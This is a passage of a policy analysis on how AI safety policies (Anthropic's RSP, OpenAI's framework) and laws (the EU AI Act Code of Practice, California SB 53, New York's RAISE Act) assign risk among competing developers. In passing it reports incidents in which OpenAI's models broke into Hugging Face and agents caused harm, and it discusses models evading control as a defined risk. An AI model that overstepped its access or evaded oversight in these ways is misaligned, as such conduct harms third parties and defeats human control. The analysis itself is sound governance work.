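| Third | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |

Every report correctly gives a figure of 10%. But each release adds 10% of a larger total, so the added risk grows from 10 points for the first release to 14.6 for the fifth. If five companies each release one model, none raises the total by more than 14.6 points, and none has to report the full 61% increase. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep".

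If the table starts in the world before modern AI, the last column uses a pre-AI baseline and the column beside it uses a post-AI one. The choice of baseline determines whether any release breaks a rule against risk increases of more than 25%. The third release breaks the rule when measured from the pre-AI baseline, but no release ever does when measured from the post-AI baseline, even though eight releases together would more than double the original risk.

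The pre-AI figure also has a weakness, because it would be unfair to blame the fifth developer for the whole 61% increase. Cancelling the fifth release would reduce the total only from 161 to 146, or by about 9%. A report that gave both figures would show that the latest increase was small and that the industry's total increase was large.

The pre-AI figure gets harder to estimate as memories and records of work without AI become less relevant. One compromise is to fix the baseline at a later date, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A rival's 2026 model is not part of that baseline, so it cannot remove this danger from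 Anthropic's assessment.

### Anthropic separates its plans from its recommendations

Each major version of Anthropic's policy has made more allowance for what competitors do. In 2023 the company wrote that it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

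Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't. Later revisions, up to version 3.4 of 8 July 2026, kept this division.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself varies by hazard. It expects to meet its recommendations on sabotage by AI and on known types of chemical and biological weapons. The weapons recommendation is to argue convincingly that its models will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not say it expects to meet its recommendations on novel weapons or automated research. For automated research, its recommendation includes security against the strongest plausible attackers,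 such as leading states. In its own plan, it promises ambitious security research projects, fuller monitoring and other measures, and says it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them apply once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated research.

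| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
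| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table may not cover the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and not all of its competitors would have strong safety measures, so it has made no commitment to delay in that case. It does say that it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the appendix does not cover.

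Uncertainty about rivals also has a different effect under Anthropic's policy than under OpenAI's clause. OpenAI must confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak before it can lower its own, so it has to keep them if it cannot find out. Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence it can proceed. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information and will have to use its judgment.

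### Risk Reports and who approves them

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, due every three to six months, normally need approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. If Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry but still wants to proceed, partly because its marginal contribution to that risk is small, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

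If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose the board. The trust's involvement makes it harder for executives to justify a dangerous release by citing a rival. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports also let Anthropic signal when it finds the risk from the whole industry unacceptable.

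However, these rules take effect only if Anthropic first concludes that the industry-wide risk is high. If it rates this absolute risk as low, it does not need a marginal argument, so it does not have to make extra disclosures or get the trust's approval, even if the rating is wrong.

### Broken promises or honest ones

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, most importantly its commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks the change will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another's commitments, but also thanks Anthropic for announcing it openly. In a second post, Mowshowitz describes version 3 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

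Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Anthropic defends the changes with its argument against pausing on its own, and adds that it would lose the ability to do safety research if it paused alone.

Both sides are partly right about how much changed. The 2024 escape clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a competitor was careless, so the old promise was weaker than many people believed. But lowering them was an exception, and Anthropic had to show that another developer had created the conditions for it. Under version 3, Anthropic is not bound by the industry standard in the first place, which is a loss for anyone who wanted to hold the company to a rule.

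Some evidence suggests that goals can work without being binding. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would match everything its paid outside testers could find. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But this is a weak test of the new approach, because the goal did not require Anthropic to give up a release while a competitor went ahead.

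### What the August 2026 Risk Report covers

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic assessing both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist. He had been sceptical of these reports but now finds them valuable, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

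The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its favourable February assessment of itself after discovering that contractors' conversations had run without bioweapons filters. A marginal comparison could have hidden such changes, because Anthropic's risk relative to its competitors might have stayed the same while every company's risk grew.

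The report covers three threats: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, points out that this list is not exhaustive, and the most notable omission is cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd to leave them out in 2026. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as one of its three main categories, and it was the first in which one of its models reached the Critical level. The same capability can therefore trigger the strictest rules at one company and be left out of the main risk assessment at another.

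Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability. In a later system card, it reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Cyber incidents also affected the August ratings, because Anthropic cited its models' behaviour in security tests as a reason for being less sure that they were aligned. But the report did not separately rate the danger of people using the models for cyberattacks.

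The section on misalignment also excludes honest mistakes, such as sloppy code, even if they have serious consequences. Mowshowitz objects that the events leading up to the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models involved mostly incidental harm of this sort. The section covers only present models, including an unreleased one called Model 2, so it doesn't estimate the risk from the models Anthropic expects to build next.

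### Whether automation caused the acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies the idea of attributable risk to the speed of AI progress. The fear is that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, and that each generation would then build the next one faster. Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

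"Dramatic acceleration" has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI's overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Second, it must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress would become still faster if the trend continued.

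Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. At twice the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81×. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that doubling the rate is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

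The requirement about causes narrows the scope considerably. If the pace of progress doubled only because companies bought more computers, it would not cross the threshold, although society would have just as little time to adapt. Anthropic makes this distinction because it wants to detect a self-reinforcing process.

The July revision settled the opposite case. Suppose that AI progress used to run at 10 units a year. Good ideas have become harder to find, and the rate would have dropped to 4 without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. The attributable effect is large, since progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without them. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the overall rate has not risen. It argues that the trend could well continue if the slowdown from other causes keeps offsetting the speed-up from AI.

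That is a reasonable way to detect a runaway process, but the warning comes late. If the other causes of the slowdown eased, progress could jump to 25 units a year, even though AI had been contributing all along. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally, and expects companies to rewrite them or work around them when a model crosses one without seeming dangerous.

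METR's review of the February report shows how weak the evidence for a rating can be. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

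METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

In the August report, Anthropic tested whether its models could find the causes of technical problems that its staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, below the 85% that Anthropic thinks would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic also concluded that AI was speeding up progress but had not yet doubled the pace.

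This second conclusion depends on why Claude Mythos Preview was several months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic believes that AI assistance did not produce the jump. An outside reviewer could have examined that reasoning, as METR had done in February. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request a review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote.

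## The European Union's Code of Practice and risks specific to a model

A company that writes its own safety policy decides which hazards the policy covers, but European Union law partly determines which hazards the company must address. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", as defined in Article 3(65).

The Act gives little detail about how to do this, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Companies can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. Meta has not signed the Code, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have, according to Soares in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

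### The definition, phrase by phrase

A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to highly capable models, has a significant impact on the EU's market, and can spread. The impact can come from how many people the models reach or from the harm the models do.

| Phrase in the definition | What it admits | What it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Dangers that need a model at the frontier, such as expert help with a pathogen | Dangers that exist equally with weaker models or with none |
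| "significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" | Modest harms that very many people suffer | Minor harms to a few people, and harms that do not touch the EU |
| "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, rights or society | Harms that have not happened yet, including externalities | Harms that nobody could reasonably have expected |
| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | A flaw that one model carries into thousands of products | Harm that stays within one customer's product |

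"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. If three models can guide a novice past a difficult step in growing a pathogen in 2026, and a hundred cheap models can by 2028, the danger is greater in 2028, but on a literal reading it is no longer specific to the most advanced models. The Code guards against excluding the gravest risks in this way by naming four that every signatory must assess.

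The same phrase excludes independent hazards, such as the two percentage points of risk in the earlier example that would exist without either model A or model B. The three joint points are harder to classify. The definition refers to "models" in the plural, and the joint points exist only because of what the two models can do together, so they could qualify if both models are at the frontier. But the Code refers throughout to risks "stemming from the model", in the singular, and does not set a baseline for estimating them. A's developer could therefore report one added point if its baseline excludes B, or four if its baseline includes B.

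The last phrase raises a similar difficulty. A value chain runs from a model's provider, through the businesses that build on the model, to their users. When AI agents from two competing companies interact on the open internet, any harm passes between separate value chains, and it is debatable whether the definition covers such harm.

Experts also disagree about how much reach should matter. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed a way to measure reach as one possible criterion for classifying models. Its study covers risks such as bias, which matter once many people use a model, even if the model's capabilities are ordinary. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter emphasise capability. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call specificity to the frontier the core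 of the definition of systemic risk. The definition's wording supports their view, because reach is only one way for a risk to have an impact, and the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The drawback is that bias in a chatbot with ordinary capabilities and 100 million users may not count as a systemic risk.

Which models the rules cover is a separate question. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update it, or to state that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier.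 (California's frontier AI law instead defines catastrophic risk by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage.)

### From a list of risks to a release

In the Code's Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market. The company begins by identifying risks. Four are compulsory:

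- **Weapons:** the model helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contributes to accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

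This list overrides some choices in the companies' own policies. Anthropic did not rate the misuse of its models for cyberattacks in its August 2026 Risk Report, and OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, but as signatories both have to assess these risks for the EU.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and to public mental health, and concentration of power. The company must consider these examples, but it decides which are systemic risks of its model.

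For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It must also gather information that does not depend on the model, for instance by studying past incidents or the capabilities of other models on the market. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", so it may be impossible to add up or even compare two companies' results.

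The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. It may release the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must strengthen its safeguards and repeat the process, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model.

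The company sets these criteria itself but must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. "Overall" here means all the risks from one model. If ten companies each correctly judged their own model's risk acceptable, the combined risk could still be unacceptable, and none of them would have broken the Code.

### Monitoring after release

Signatories must keep gathering information about a model while it is on the market, from sources such as user feedback, software repositories and known malware. They must update their report to the AI Office if something seriously undermines their case for release, such as an incident involving their model or a similar one. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

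For serious incidents, a company must send an initial report within a fixed time after it learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

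The duty to report applies even if the model contributed only indirectly. If models from two signatories cause a breach together, both companies must report it, and neither has to work out its share of the blame first. The Code therefore handles joint hazards better after an incident than before one.

### Where other AI systems come in

The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's tendency to collude with other models, come into conflict with them or coordinate badly with them. It also includes a model's access to other AI systems as tools, and interactions with other systems in general. Signatories must consider these sources when they look for risks in their own model.

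However, interaction is not one of the compulsory risks, and the Code does not explicitly require developers to test a model alongside a competitor's. The closest requirement is that tests match the model's expected use, including the tools it will have. If customers are likely to connect A to B, A's developer should arguably test that combination. If an attacker might use A to find flaws in software and B to exploit them, the developer's tests should get as much out of A as the attacker could. It is less clear that the developer must also obtain B and test the two together.

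The AI Office is better placed to notice such combinations because it receives the full report on every signatory's model. Each report must include the information the office needs to understand how the model changes the "systemic risk landscape". The examples are mostly technical advances, such as new training methods, but the wording is broad enough to cover a model that makes its competitors' products more dangerous.

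### "Similarly safe or safer" models

To avoid repeating every test for a model that barely differs from an older one, the Code lets a signatory treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, judging each risk separately. The reference model must normally have been through the full process with an acceptable result, and the signatory must know it well enough that it could have assessed it itself. For another developer's model, this includes access to the trained parameters.

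The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need outside evaluation for that risk. The company is also exempt from some duties to publish summaries and give outside researchers access. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company does not have to provide the six-monthly updates.

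The Code's rule on reference models is safer than the marginal-risk clauses in company policies, because a company cannot use a competitor's dangerous model to justify its own. But a model on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It also seems that a model that qualified as similarly safe could become the reference for the next one. A company that checks minor gains one at a time could then miss their combined effect, as with marginal-risk comparisons.

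The rule also works poorly for joint hazards. Suppose A's developer assessed A before B existed and now plans to replace A with A2, which has identical benchmark scores. Because B is now on sale, A2 will add four points of risk instead of one. The benchmarks can't show this because the change is outside the model. The first condition should rule out the exemption, but it will do so only if the developer has thought of the combination with B.

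Another exemption does let a company rely on other developers' weak protections. A signatory does not have to apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. As with Google DeepMind's similar clause, the reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

### Outside evaluators

If a model is not similarly safe or safer, evaluators from outside the company must test it too. They need expertise in the risk and in testing models, and they must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. A signatory that searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable can proceed without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

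Evaluators must also have enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks, though this is not a fixed minimum. SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra model.

The AI Office is working out how to judge whether evaluators are good enough. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a workshop where the Office proposed scoring them on qualifications and independence. Better evaluators would make the results more reliable, but they would still be testing one company's model.

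### What changed between the drafts

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk. Four were early versions of the risks that companies must now consider, and the other two were large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only those four remained on the compulsory list, and discrimination had become one of the further risks that companies might consider.

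Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the drafters were making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final text partly meets this objection, because signatories must now look for risks in those areas, though they can still conclude that none is systemic. It still lists automated research as a possible source of risk and as part of loss of control. A company must therefore consider whether automated research could lead to a model that people can't control, but the Code does not list faster AI development as a risk in its own right.

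The drafters also shortened the Code, from 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final version. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the final version had less detail on companies' risk frameworks and relied more on general principles. This gives companies more freedom to choose their methods but makes their assessments harder to compare.

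Meta objected even to the shorter version of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports. The complaint has some basis, since the Code sets schedules and procedures for what the Act states in general terms. But Meta is free to comply with the Act in another way, and because the Code focuses on frontier models, its scope is narrower than many critics in politics and civil society wanted.

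The drafters accepted that their text would age. They recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

### The Digital Services Act and harms that platforms share

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, uses "systemic risk" more broadly. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. The article names four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children and personal well-being.

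Article 34 covers hazards that the AI Act's first phrase would exclude, because a harm does not have to be new or specific to advanced technology. For example, a platform must consider election disinformation even though people spread it long before the platform existed and also spread it on rival services.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act apply different tests to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 34 of that act, the test is whether the service created the risk. The AI Act's definition would raise the question of whether making such images takes a frontier model, and much older image generators could make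 them. The Code mentions such images among its examples, but a provider could argue that they don't meet the definition.

Covering shared harms does not determine how much of each harm one firm is responsible for. A false rumour might start on one platform, spread on another and reach more people through a search engine. Each company has to assess its own service, and an independent auditor checks every year whether the company met its obligations. The auditor's verdict is positive, positive with comments or negative.

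In the first audit reports, which platforms published in late 2024, auditors identified failings at individual companies. Such an audit can establish that a platform assessed election risks poorly, but not what share of the damage to an election the platform caused, because the auditor has a right to that platform's data but not to its rivals'. The law also provides for an annual report by EU regulators on the most prominent and recurrent risks. This report can show that many platforms have the same problem, but that does not measure their combined effect.

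The audits suggest that regulators can require a company to examine a shared harm without first calculating the company's share of it. AI developers could have a similar duty to examine joint hazards, even if nobody can divide the three points between A and B.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

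Under the detailed rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can require access to a model's parameters and source code. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see how the Commission is testing the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings.

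The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The legal news service Mondaq gives the date as 29 August in *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

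In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before. Uuk, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

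The Commission's AI Office also clarified the Code at a July meeting with signatories, saying that companies should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, from the German outlet Digital Magazin, adds that the office tied their use to strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This makes it riskier for a signatory to weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor doing the same, although the office did not prohibit it.

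The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how each company should assign responsibility internally for managing, monitoring, overseeing and checking systemic risk. It does not help to divide responsibility for a joint hazard between companies.

The public can see only part of the results. Daws reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026) that OpenAI described in July how its safety work fits the Code. But companies send their full model reports to the AI Office. They have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

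In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want it to be able to go beyond information requests where necessary, by running its own evaluations, imposing fines and banning models from the market. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise an earlier appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the rules are enforced for years.

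## California's frontier AI law and its independent verifiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets two numerical thresholds for a risk's impact, one in casualties and one in dollars. The EU's AI Act gives no figure for when an impact becomes "significant". SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the computing power used to train them. A frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

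SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. It does not forbid them to release models above some level of risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes the dilemma behind this choice. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The act's definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks the disclosed evidence covers.

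### Fifty casualties, a billion dollars, one incident

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

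- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight leaves out many cyberattacks. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid and directs every stage, the attack has human oversight. It could cause more than $1 billion in damage and still not count, unless the model also evaded someone's control. The European Code of Practice covers such an attack because its cyber offence risk includes people who use a model as a tool. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which California's law covers only when it leads to one of the listed crimes, such as theft by deception.

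"Materially contribute" in SB 53 is a looser test of causation than "uniquely enabling" in Meta's framework. A model that an attacker used can have contributed materially even if another model would have worked as well. However, the act does not define "materially", so a court would have to decide how small a contribution can be. If an attacker got a hundredth of the necessary help from each of a hundred models, a court might find that no model contributed materially.

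The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. Suppose autonomous agents carry out 40 unrelated thefts in a year, each costing $100 million. The total is $4 billion, but each theft is a tenth of the threshold. (If the thefts belonged to one campaign, the state could argue that they were one incident, since the act does not define that term either.) Similarly, a chatbot that worsened its users' mental illnesses could contribute to hundreds of deaths over several years without posing a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. California has separate laws on companion chatbots, but a company can leave this kind of harm out of its SB 53 assessment.

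### What the exclusions remove

The act then excludes three sources of risk, even if the harm would be large enough to count.

The exclusion for public information covers anything a frontier model outputs that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, such as the ones behind chatbots. If a frontier model outputs a method for making a toxin, and a textbook in a public library contains the same method, the risk from that output does not count. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot, because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model.

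California's law therefore uses a pre-AI baseline. A developer cannot argue, as several company policies allow, that its model's dangerous answers are harmless because a rival's model gives them too. The baseline is similar to the one used in the biology trials.

The exclusion covers only information that exists elsewhere in similar form. If a model identifies the mistake behind a failed cell culture from a user's photograph, the exclusion does not apply, because no textbook contains that advice. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a chatbot's answer that someone has posted on a public website. If the website counts as a source other than a foundation model, the exclusion will remove more of the models' own contribution as people publish more AI-written text.

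The exclusion for lawful federal activity depends on who acts. For example, the law does not count the risk that a US military agency will use a frontier model to run a lawful cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property abroad. It does count the risk that a criminal group's autonomous agent will do the same damage, even if the model and its contribution are identical. The exclusion may exist because a state has limited power over federal operations, but readers of an SB 53 risk summary should not assume that the summary covers military use.

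The last exclusion covers harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software", if the model did not materially contribute. For example, an autonomous hacking agent might use one frontier model to write its attacks and another only to translate its log files into English. If the agent caused $2 billion of damage, only the translation model's developer could rely on the exclusion. If one model had instead found the security flaws and the other had exploited them, both would have contributed materially, and neither developer could use the exclusion.

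Joint hazards can therefore be catastrophic risks under SB 53. This exclusion changes little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. The act requires each large developer to assess whether "a frontier model" has dangerous capabilities, using thresholds the developer sets. Like the European Code, it does not explicitly require joint tests with a competitor's model, so a joint hazard can meet the definition and still be missing from both companies' assessments.

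### Causation in New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally had a more detailed test of causation. The signed version covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". If another person inflicted the harm, the law attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's action was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or safety procedures.

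The prevention condition could have allowed a developer to make the substitution argument from company policies by claiming that no change to its own model would have prevented the harm.

Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments replaced this test with wording close to California's. The new wording is simpler and lowers the casualty threshold, but it gives courts less guidance about harm that a user inflicts with a model's help. *Trust but Verify* counts New York's law, along with one in Illinois, among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

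### A compute threshold that can miss the frontier

Under SB 53, a foundation model is a frontier model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. For example, a model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training run and 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is below the threshold. If the developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on an update, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the updated model is a frontier model.

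In December 2026 it became clear that many leading models fall below this threshold. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on how the company's models have improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that these operation counts include reinforcement learning, as California's threshold does. A commenter there notes that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold.

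A model below the threshold cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" under the law, whatever it can do, because the definition covers only frontier models. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained one model above the threshold, but its duties to publish risk assessments would apply only to models above it. The act encourages developers to report serious incidents with smaller models but does not require it. The public has lost little information so far, because Anthropic publishes system cards for its new models anyway, but it has lost the assurance that the law would compel the company to keep doing so.

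Forecasters had mostly worried that compute thresholds would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising their thresholds.

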